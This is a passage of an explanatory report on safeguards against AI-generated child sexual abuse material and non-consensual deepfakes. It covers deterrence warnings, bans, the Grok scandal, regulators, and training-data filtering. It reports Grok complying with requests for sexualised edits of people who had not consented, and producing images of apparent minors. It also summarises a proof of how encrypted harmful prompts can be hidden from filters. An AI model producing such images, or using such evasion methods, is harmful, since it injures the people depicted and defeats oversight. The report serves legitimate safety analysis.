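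In a much larger trial, starting in February 2021, Pornhub showed a warning to British users whose search terms suggested an interest in CSAM. A year later, it added a chatbot that offered help. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard et al., 2024) found that almost 82% of the 2.2 million sessions with a warning had only one. In 5,637 sessions, users continued these searches despite repeated warnings.

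The 82% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody measured how often people repeated such searches before the warnings began. Some of the 82% would have stopped anyway, especially since some of the search terms were ambiguous. The figure also counts sessions rather than people. The site recognised returning visitors by a cookie, so someone who deleted it or used private browsing could appear as several people who each stopped after one warning.

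The trial's other comparisons also point to some effect. Suspicious searches fell as a share of all searches over the period. The share was about 9% higher in July 2023, when the chatbot was off for most of the month, than in July 2022. But the two months were a year apart, and Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning in between. Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 recorded visits to the support service's website, about one visit per 5,700 appearances.

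Ó Ciardha and colleagues got far more people to click on a link to help, but couldn't detect any fall in searches for CSAM. Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web (a part of the internet built to hide who its users are), blocks these searches and shows a page about an anonymous self-help programme. In September 2025, the researchers redesigned the page and tested eight persuasive messages and a neutral one. Clicks on help links rose from 8.73% of warnings to 15.67%. The rate was 12.17% with the neutral message, so the new layout may account for about half of the increase. The most effective message stressed the harm to children.

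The share of searches that triggered a warning did not change measurably. The estimate was a fall of about 8% in the odds, but the data were compatible with anything from a 25% fall to a 13% rise. People already saw a warning before the redesign, so the trial compared two warnings and didn't measure the effect of having one at all. Because Ahmia doesn't track its users, the trial couldn't show whether any particular person had stopped making such searches.

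Google has had somewhat more success with the box it shows above the results when people search for child sexual abuse material. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Ó Ciardha et al., 2026) reports that after Google changed the box's wording and format in several countries, fewer people triggered it again in the same session. Calls to helplines rose in five countries where Google introduced the box.

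Suppose a provider closes an account at the third catch. In the model, the chance that something gets through is 11% if all users carry on until then, 8% if a third of them give up after each warning, and 4.7% if 82% do. The last figure is almost as low as with a ban at the first catch. It doesn't depend on why people stop, so the missing baseline on Pornhub matters less here than for judging the warning itself.

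OpenAI has some advantages over a search engine. It can link a warning to an account, and its users are more likely to believe a threat of consequences than people on the dark web are. Its 24-hour pause also takes away a tool many people use for work. But ChatGPT users can reword a request in ways searchers usually can't, and a successful attempt creates new material instead of finding an old file. A 24-hour pause also gives little reason for concern to someone who opens an account on an uncensored service only to make fake nudes.

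Newsroom America reports that Scanlan independently evaluated a trial of OpenAI's messages, but gives no results. He also advised on the scheme, so he isn't an entirely detached judge. Published results would be valuable because they might be the first from a chatbot. When the Pornhub trial ended, Scanlan told the Internet Watch Foundation that several large platforms had used deterrence messages but he had never seen their evaluations made public.

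### What counts of bans and reports leave out

OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, according to its published figures, about 79 times the 947 it sent in the first half of 2024. The increase could mean that abuse rose sharply or that OpenAI was finding much more of it. The company cited user growth, new features that let people upload images, and more staff and technology for reviewing them.

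We can't tell these causes apart from the number of reports alone. If a company's classifier goes from catching 30% of abusive uploads to 90%, the company will send three times as many reports even though the amount of abuse hasn't changed. A service that never checks its users' files may send none. The number of reports can also exceed the number of people reported, because someone with five accounts can cause five reports. Many reports concern files that people uploaded, so they are weak evidence of how often the model itself produced something prohibited.

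Figures on bans are harder to find. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI promises immediate bans but doesn't say how many accounts it has closed. The figure from invideo AI, one ban for every four flagged cases, comes without a total. Even a total would mostly measure enforcement effort. To judge whether bans work, outsiders would need to know how many banned users came back, how long the company took to notice, and how much prohibited material they had made by then. The Community Safety Report that OpenAI plans to publish in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), would be a natural place for these figures.

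### The Tumbler Ridge account

A ban can also work as intended and still leave a dangerous person free to act. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the account was detected by systems that scan for misuse, including possible violence. OpenAI said human investigators were also involved.

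CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff considered contacting the police but decided not to. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which at the time required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

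CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the shooter also had a second account and got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI discovered the account only after the police had released her name, so until then it did not know which account to monitor.

Nobody has established that ChatGPT helped her carry out the attack, or that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented it. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Families of victims have sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the failure to alert the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the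 German broadcaster DW reported. In a letter quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote that if the company found the same account today, it would refer it to the police.

A lower threshold for referring users to the police would catch more cases like this one, but the police would also have to look at more harmless people. Suppose a company bans 20,000 people a year for violent content, and ten of them are planning an attack. If it refers them all, the police have to look at 2,000 people for each real attacker, and most will be novelists, angry teenagers or people with disturbing fantasies. If it refers only the most worrying 1,000, and these include eight of the ten, the police look at 125 people for each attacker but don't hear about the other two.

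CSAM is easier to handle because uploading it is already a crime, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next. Non-consensual intimate imagery of adults is harder because American law doesn't require companies to report it, as it does with CSAM, and a provider often can't tell who is in the picture. Banning the user may protect future victims but do nothing for someone whose picture the user has already saved. A service that keeps no names or logs would have very little to give the police in any of these cases.

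In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would notify parents with linked accounts when a teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes improvements in recognising warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. Someone with two accounts can still split those signs between them, unless the company works out that both belong to the same person.

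## What has happened on services that allowed sexual images?

OpenAI never launched its adult mode, so the evidence has to come from companies that did allow sexual images. The best-documented case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok is available on the social network X and through its own website and app. By one estimate, Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X over eleven days around New Year 2026. An unknown share showed real people who had not consented. Throughout this time, xAI had filters, a written ban on pornographic pictures of real people and the power to close accounts. After xAI tightened its controls in January, the share of sampled images on X that showed scantily dressed people fell from about half to under a tenth, but Grok's own site and app could still produce much more explicit pictures.

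### From "spicy" mode to the edit button

The fullest account of these events is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. Grok began making images in August 2024, at first with another company's model. In March 2025 xAI let people request images by tagging the @Grok account in a thread on X, and about a month later they could ask the account to edit pictures too. In July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit.

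Each of these changes was an ordinary improvement to an image editor, but together they let anyone on X have Grok convincingly alter a picture of a stranger and post it publicly in the same thread.

In August 2025 xAI added "spicy" mode, which let users make pictures and short videos with nudity. A reporter for The Verge tried it soon after launch and got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits "[d]epicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner", as well as any sexualisation of children. Musk later said that with adult content switched on, Grok should allow the upper-body nudity found in R-rated films, but only for imaginary adults. This is a sensible limit for a permissive service, because the service then doesn't have to determine whether a real person consented. The Verge's video suggests that months before the scandal, xAI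 wasn't enforcing this limit reliably.

On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. X and xAI told the Canadian investigators that they learned of the abuse on 28 December and began a crisis procedure that day. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the start of the surge in these images to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. If both dates are right, the companies knew about the abuse three days before the surge began.

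The new limits came on 8 January (many news reports give the 9th) and 14 January, and they reached the three versions of Grok at different times.

| Way of using Grok | Who sees the result | When xAI blocked sexualised images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account, which replies in threads on X | Everyone who can see the thread | 8 January |
| The Grok chatbot inside X | The user, and anyone with a link | 14 January |
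| Grok's own website and app | The user, and anyone with a link | 14 January |

On 8 January xAI also stopped people without a paid X subscription from making images through the @Grok account. The 14 January block applied to paying users too. X said the block covered edits that put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

### Why the existing controls didn't prevent it

xAI told the commissioner that it had input and output filters before the scandal, including classifiers that looked for key words such as "child", and that it compared files with lists of known CSAM. The lists couldn't have helped much, because almost every picture was new. X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who deliberately got around the safeguards. Some certainly did, but a filter that gives way on this scale within days was weak to begin with.

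The written ban on pornographic likenesses also didn't clearly cover pictures that can humiliate someone without being pornographic, such as one of a colleague in a bikini. In January, X extended its limits to revealing clothing, which partly changed the rule and partly improved enforcement of the old one.

xAI had considered misuse before the launch. Its privacy assessment noted that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. As a precaution, xAI limited how much people could do without logging in, so that it could link most abuse to an account and close it. The Canadian investigators found that the company had rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk and had not considered that a large number of users might make them at once. Closing accounts works against a few persistent offenders. It does much less when a fashion spreads across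 a social network and each user makes only one or two pictures.

X's own risk reports contained a similar omission. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of the three reports X has published mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents, obtained by the *Washington Post*, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

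Grok combined a permissive model with weak filters, a tiny safety team and a button that encouraged people to edit strangers' photographs. The case is good evidence that this combination fails, but it can't be generalized to all uncensored models, since it reveals little about how a permissive model would perform behind filters as thorough as those OpenAI tested on its own image generator.

### How many images, and of what

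The @Grok account posted its pictures in public, so three outside groups were able to count them. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, examined a sample from the last week of December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a sample from a slightly later period and used it to estimate the total for all of X. The *New York Times* made a deliberately conservative estimate for a nine-day period.

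| | Images examined or estimated | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 25 December to 1 January | Sample of about 20,000 | People in minimal attire | About half |
| CCDH, 29 December to 8 January | Sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million | Sexualised pictures of men, women or children | 65% |
| *New York Times*, nine days | 4.4 million | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% |

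The CCDH's 65% corresponds to about 3 million images and the newspaper's 41% to 1.8 million. The two estimates are compatible because the newspaper counted only pictures of women and reported a minimum, while the CCDH included men and children and covered two more days. By either estimate, Grok posted an average of at least 200,000 sexualised images a day.

Neither figure is a count of illegal images. The CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as people in sexual positions. Musk's bikini picture of himself would meet that definition, although he chose to publish it. The CCDH also didn't look at the prompts, so its figure includes both edited photographs of real people and pictures of people who don't exist. To count the illegal images of adults, a researcher would need to know for each one whether the person was real,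 whether they had agreed, and whether the picture was intimate enough to break the law in a particular country. They could judge only the last of these from the picture alone, and not in every case.

The same problem is more serious in the figure for children. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children in its sample, or 0.5%, and scaled this up to 23,338 across X, so each image in the sample represents about 231 on the site. Even if the CCDH classified all 101 correctly, chance could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from appearance adds uncertainty, especially for teenagers.

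The CCDH's count doesn't establish how many of these images were CSAM, though Vergnolle describes them as at least 23,000 items of CSAM. Whether a picture of a child in swimwear meets the legal definition depends on the pose and the country. AI Forensics reported a higher share, 2%, but it counted everyone who looked 18 or younger, which includes some adults. Even if only a tenth of the CCDH's estimate were illegal, Grok would still have published more than 2,000 illegal images of children in eleven days.

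The counts also leave out everything that people made on Grok's own site and app, where results are private by default. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked X and xAI how many harmful deepfakes Grok had made. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes made on its own site and app. The 126 posts are a minimum, because they include only what users in Canada noticed and reported and X agreed to remove. xAI's answer is more worrying for anyone who hopes to moderate a permissive model, because a company needs a reliable count of failures to tell whether its filters are improving.

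### The January limits as a before-and-after test

AI Forensics sampled the @Grok account's images again on 13 and 14 January. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% showed people in minimal attire, compared with about half before. If the number of other images had stayed the same, a fall from 50% to 10% would mean 89% fewer revealing ones. The real drop was probably larger, because people without a subscription could no longer use the account to make any images.

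The fall mainly reflects changes made before the technical limits of 14 January, because AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January. The @Grok account's new filters had been in place since 8 January. Two of the earlier changes, the block on sexualised images and the restriction to paying users, came on the same day, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Requiring a subscription excludes most users, and the need for a payment method may discourage people who fear being identified. Some of the fall may have happened anyway as the craze passed and the press coverage frightened people off.

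X reported a smaller improvement, telling the commissioner in March that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. X may have been counting something narrower than minimal attire, so the two results could both be correct. X didn't give the original number, and the commissioner objected that half of it could still be very large. The commissioner also objected that xAI had supplied no figures for its own site and app.

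The worst material may never have been on X. Working with the magazine *Wired*, AI Forensics found that Grok's site and app could produce far more explicit images than the @Grok account, including full nudity and sexual acts. As of 19 January, it was still finding pictures and videos from Grok Imagine that seemed to show minors, though some of these could have been made before the limits. Users whom the @Grok account refused could use the app instead, where outsiders would not see the results. The sharp fall on X therefore overstates the limits' overall effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

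In February, Reuters reported that nine of its reporters had given the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating edits, often explaining that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, a fall small enough to be chance with so few requests. The reporters chose requests that a careful service should refuse, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But Grok sometimes went ahead even when told plainly that the person had not consented. Better image recognition would not fix that, although a filter that checked the prompt properly would.

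xAI has since gone further. According to the Canadian report, by June it had stopped non-paying users from making pictures and videos in the Imagine section of its site, improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing, and begun testing a filter that takes more of the context into account. No independent measurement of these changes seems to exist.

xAI greatly reduced the visible abuse on X within two weeks of starting its crisis procedure while keeping the same product, so the measures were evidently available before the launch. At the CCDH's average rate, Grok posted roughly 270,000 more sexualised images for each day the companies waited.

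### What the regulators have concluded

In findings published on 11 June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that both companies had broken the law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and by doing so for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

The first conclusion depended on who is responsible for a generated picture. X and xAI argued that the user is, because the user chooses the photograph and writes the prompt. They also said that users made the pictures for personal and artistic purposes, which the privacy law would not cover. The commissioner answered that the companies collect the photographs, run the tool and earn money from it. In the commissioner's view, a deepfake is the victim's personal information even though the body in it is fake, and the company that makes it needs the victim's express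 consent.

The office accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a social network, but it didn't excuse the companies, because they had chosen to build the service that way. If a company can't check consent, it has to make sure that the pictures don't appear. This is stricter than the usual arrangement online, where a platform removes illegal material once it learns of it.

The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they showed that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused, but agreed to annual outside audits with statistics on how well the safeguards work, regular searches for deepfakes that got through, and quarterly progress reports. The office therefore called the complaint well-founded but unresolved. It acknowledged that xAI now had several layers of protection, but said the company had not shown that they worked. In a separate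 statement, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for the power to issue fines and binding orders.

The British case is still open. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. In February it announced its own test, in which its researchers would use X and Grok through accounts that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom has not published the results, which could be the best outside evidence on how well the January limits worked. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, explains that it has narrowed the case to illegal content.

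Ofcom had also found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without deciding whether there had been a breach. If Ofcom finds a breach in the rest of the case, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

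The British law applies more easily to the @Grok account than to a private chatbot. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the law treats an AI image shared by a user on a social network like any other post. A chatbot is exempt if it interacts only with its user, doesn't search several websites and can't generate pornography. Most uncensored image services would not be exempt because they can generate pornography.

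The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The central question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not decided this by early December. Vergnolle thinks it is fairly clear that X did not, because Grok is either part of X or closely related to it and X's risk reports ignored it. She sees the case as a test of the law itself, since almost nothing else the law covers is as widely agreed to be illegal as CSAM.

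### A legal standard for safeguards

The EU also passed a law banning "nudifying" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU's member governments and its Parliament each added one in 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

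The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers CSAM and realistic intimate or sexual material depicting an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A provider breaks the law if its system's purpose is to make such material, as with sites that advertise that they undress people.

A provider of a general image generator breaks the law only if two conditions are both met. First, the system can produce the material in a foreseeable and repeatable way, without significant technical modification. Second, the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct misuse once someone observes or reports it.

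A permissive generator can therefore be lawful, and a single forbidden picture doesn't prove that its provider broke the law. But a rule in the terms of service won't protect a provider whose system produces such pictures on request. An earlier version of the law, described in European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, seems stricter. It exempts systems whose effective safety measures prevent users from creating the images, and one could read any user's success as proof that the measures weren't effective.

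AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit group that studies automated systems, warned in April that a broad ban could hurt open-source developers. It argued that providers should not be liable for other people's misuse of their systems if they take appropriate precautions and the systems don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. The final wording partly reflects this position.

The law sets no maximum failure rate for a safeguard to count as reliable. The Commission has published draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, but Grok already had a form of abuse detection in December 2025. A maximum failure rate would help, but only with an agreed test for measuring it. OpenAI's generator showed an unsafe picture for about 0.5% of hostile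 sexual prompts in September, whereas Grok complied with 67% of the Reuters requests in late January. The tests are too different for a precise comparison. A regulator would still have little difficulty telling these two systems apart, but systems with failure rates between theirs will be harder to judge.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifying sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide, so even perfect enforcement in the EU would leave about five-sixths of their traffic unaffected.

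Mantzarlis and his co-author, Benjamin Shultz, tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This doesn't prove that the sites would break the law, because an invented person can't refuse consent. A site could also have recognised the picture as artificial and let it through for that reason. But that explanation is hard to believe, because the sites' main visible safeguard was a tick-box or a pop-up warning about consent. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest giving regulators access to the sites' internal processing, or permission to test the sites with real photographs that people have donated.

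Enforcement also depends on national authorities that may not be ready. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Partly for this reason, regulators are also turning to the companies through which users reach these sites. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep nudifying apps off their services.

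### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai changed its rules under pressure from other companies well before the EU's ban. It is a site where people share image models and add-ons that alter them, and it also offers an online image generator. It had long allowed sexual images of invented adults but forbidden those of real people and children, much as xAI's written rules did.

In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that staff at OctoML, which provided computing for Civitai's generator, had seen images that they thought could count as child sexual abuse material. OctoML soon ended the arrangement. A small company that rents its computers can suddenly lose its service if a supplier loses confidence in its filters, regardless of what a regulator might have decided.

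In April 2025 Civitai banned several more kinds of sexual content, such as depictions of incest, and tightened its rules on how users label adult images. It said payment companies had demanded changes. The concessions weren't enough, and in May its card processor stopped serving it. Civitai told users that the processor no longer wanted to support sites with AI-generated explicit material, even when it was legal. Later that month Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including non-sexual ones, citing new laws as well as its payment problems.

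The last change addresses non-consensual imagery better than the earlier ones. While the site hosted add-ons that imitated real people, it had to catch every attempt to use one in its generator for a sexual picture. Removing the add-ons takes away the easiest way to make these pictures, but also prevents people from using them for harmless portraits and parodies.

Payment companies can act much faster than regulators. Civitai changed its rules within weeks, while the British and European cases against X have lasted most of a year. But a card processor is concerned with its own legal risk and reputation, and has little reason to distinguish between an erotic drawing of an invented adult and a fake nude of a real person. It also doesn't publish its evidence or hear appeals from users. Payment pressure works best on companies that want to stay respectable, and a nudifying site that takes cryptocurrency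 has much less to lose by ignoring it.

### What leaked databases reveal

Researchers cannot see most of what people make on private generators, but a few companies have exposed it by accident. In March 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding a database with no password that belonged to GenNomis, an image generator run by a South Korean company. It held about 95,000 records. Many of the files were explicit images, some of which appeared to show children, and others altered celebrities to look like children. GenNomis's guidelines prohibited such material. The site went offline after *Wired* contacted the company.

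A database of finished images contains no record of blocked requests, so nobody outside the company can tell from it how often the filters worked. Fowler also didn't publish the share of files that were illegal. But even a few illegal images show that the service had made and stored prohibited material without removing it, contrary to what an outsider would have assumed from the guidelines alone.

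In December 2025 Fowler described another open database like GenNomis's, this one linked to several image-editing services and containing more than a million pictures and videos. Most were pornographic, and some seemed to combine real people's faces with artificial nude bodies. These finds come from one researcher who looks for badly protected databases, so they probably over-represent companies that are careless about security, and those companies may well neglect their filters too.

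Such a leak further harms the people in the pictures. Someone may have made a fake nude for private use, but the leak makes it available to anyone who finds the address, and the victim may only then learn that it exists. The leak can also expose the original photographs that users uploaded.

This complicates the case for keeping records, because a provider that stores its users' images to look for abuse is also collecting the material it most needs to keep from spreading. It can reduce the danger by deleting images sooner than prompts, scores and account details. But American law requires it to preserve the evidence for a time when it has reported suspected CSAM, so it can't delete everything, and it has to protect those files better than GenNomis protected its own.

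## Are outside filters enough, or must the model itself be limited?

xAI cut the visible abuse on X within two weeks by changing the controls around Grok, but people could still get more explicit pictures from Grok's own app. One could conclude that xAI needed better filters, or that it should never have built a model able to draw such pictures. The evidence favours different answers for different material. Keeping children and sexual content apart in training makes sexual images of children somewhat harder to produce, but it does almost nothing for a real adult whose photograph someone uploads.

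### Why keep the rules outside the model

Whether a picture is allowed often depends on facts that a developer can't know when training the model, such as the user's age or whether the person in a photograph agreed to an edit. A service can look for these facts when a request arrives, and it can change its rules quickly. For example, Anthropic loosened its biology limits on Claude Fable 5 by retraining a classifier, which is a much smaller job than retraining the model itself.

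Outside filters also let one model serve different users under different limits. If the limits are in the weights, users who require different limits may need a separate model, as OpenAI's cybersecurity customers did.

Filters are also easier to test and replace. A developer can run a new filter on images reviewed last month, count its mistakes and switch to it if it does better. Training a model to refuse one more thing can change how it handles other requests, so the developer has to test the whole model again. And if the model refuses nothing, a lawful request for an anatomical drawing is blocked only when a filter wrongly flags it, and the developer can count those errors and try to fix them.

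### Why limit the model

If a model never refuses, every harmful request that the filters miss produces a harmful output. Suppose users make A attempts to get prohibited pictures, the model produces one in a fraction s of those attempts, and the filters miss a fraction m of the pictures. Users then receive A × s × m prohibited pictures. With 10,000 attempts and a miss rate of 2%, users receive 200 prohibited pictures if the model always complies and 20 if it complies one time in ten.

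This assumes m stays the same, but it may not. If the model mainly refuses blatant requests that the filters would have caught anyway, m rises as s falls. This happened with OpenAI's thinking mode, which drew far fewer forbidden pictures, though almost as many still reached users. Removing an ability might avoid this problem, because the model would fail at innocent-sounding requests as well as blatant ones.

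The ability to generate CSAM is hard to remove from an image model, because the model may have it even if its developer removed every abusive image from the training data. Image models can combine things they learned separately, which researchers call compositional generalisation. A model that has learned adult sexual content from some pictures and the appearance of children from others may be able to combine them.

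Text models have a similar problem. Illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, turned up in OpenAI's planned adult mode, according to the *Financial Times* account cited in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). In Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, says more generally that a company that doesn't draw a hard line will have "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

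### Safety by Design

Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit, have tried to get developers to deal with combined concepts during training. Thorn (2024) lists eleven companies that agreed to their Safety by Design principles, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to remove CSAM from their training data and, more vaguely, to "address the risk" of that data containing both depictions of children and adult sexual content. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* makes a firmer commitment to separate the two.

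Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which several of the companies helped write, asks developers of open models to make "best efforts" to keep children out of any image, video or audio training set that contains adult sexual content. For models that make people look younger, it advises against training on any adult sexual content. For closed models, whose providers can see prompts and outputs, it recommends scanning both.

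That division doesn't suit a hosted uncensored model well. Its provider can scan everything, but the model has learned adult content that it could combine with depictions of children. Thorn's later advice, *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025), fits better. It recommends separating the training data, without limiting this to open models, biasing the model against child nudity, and scanning prompts and outputs for hosted models. Thorn sells some of the scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in the last recommendation.

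It is hard to tell how many companies separate sexual content from depictions of children in their data. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collected the companies' own accounts, which Thorn did not check. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, said it separated the two. Its detector for sexual content was about 95% accurate, but its age estimates were less accurate. Mistral AI said it removed all nudity from its image data, which is simpler but would not work for an adult image service. The entries for Google and Meta describe removing CSAM but do not mention separating lawful pictures of children from lawful adult content. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, warned that removing CSAM "isn't enough" and that more companies needed a plan for combined concepts.

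### Does separation work?

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* has the most direct test. The researchers used two collections, one of 2.3 million captioned pictures and one of 34.3 million pictures with faces. For each collection, they trained two image models from scratch, one on all the pictures and one on those left after an automatic filter removed the pictures it classified as showing children. They filtered out children rather than sexual content because "child" is easier to define.

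The researchers couldn't lawfully test the models with CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. The filtered models' training data included plenty of glasses but relatively few children, so the models would have to combine the two. Human raters judged whether the pictures showed what the researchers had asked for.

The filtered models were worse at it, but not by enough. About 23% of prompts worked with the smaller collection and 30% with the larger, so a user would have needed at most 12 and 9 prompts, respectively, for a 95% chance of at least one success. With the unfiltered models, a user would have needed only a few prompts fewer. Anyone able to retrain the filtered models could undo almost all of the protection.

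A likely reason is that the filter missed about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger one. Two other results suggest that complete removal works much better against ordinary prompting. The researchers tried more than 100 times to get an older model to draw a cartoon character invented after its training, and it never did. They also cite an earlier project whose developers removed all pictures of people and then couldn't get the model to draw people. But a model that can't draw people is useless for most purposes, and pictures of one cartoon character are much easier to leave out than pictures of children.

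Removing sexual images from the training data has not fully prevented a model from generating them. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures that an automatic tool had scored as highly sexual, but other researchers still got explicit images from the model.

Filtering also made the children in the models' images look older. Raters put their average age at about 15, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. This may deter people who want images of young children, but it could also make the images harder for an output filter to catch, because a 15-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult than a 7-year-old. The researchers didn't test whether detectors missed more of these images.

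Filtering also impaired lawful uses. The filter removed more than a quarter of each collection, and in a sample of the smaller one, about 65% of the pictures it flagged contained no child. The filtered models drew older-looking mothers, and one had more trouble drawing playgrounds. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. Labelling the larger collection took eight high-end chips nine days, so labelling two billion pictures would take 300 such chips about two weeks.

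Glasses are an imperfect stand-in for sexual content, and the experiment covered only pictures with visible faces. The researchers expect models trained on billions of pictures to combine concepts more easily, which would make filtering even weaker. They also tested filtering alone, without the input filters and bans a hosted service would use, so the result doesn't measure what separation would add to a full set of controls.

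### What mathematicians can prove about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models have no efficient prompt filter. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, can't examine the model's weights while in use, and has to let through a large and varied supply of innocent prompts. Under these conditions, someone can construct a model and harmful prompts that the filter can't tell from innocent ones.

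The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version they use, the puzzle's maker multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, then chooses another number, r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The maker knows the two primes and can use them to shorten the calculation to a few thousand steps. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to do all t squarings one after another, and using more computers doesn't help. If t is a billion, the maker needs a few thousand steps and the solver needs a billion.

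Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request with a key derived from the solution to a puzzle, then hide the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. Their specially constructed model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out, but a filter with much less time can't find it. They also prove that versions of this attack defeat more powerful filters, but these versions require a model that shares a secret with the abuser or has its own encryption key.

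They prove a similar result for output filters, even ones that run longer than the model, but they assume that neither the model nor the filter can work out how harmful an answer is. Their example is a business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain customers. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

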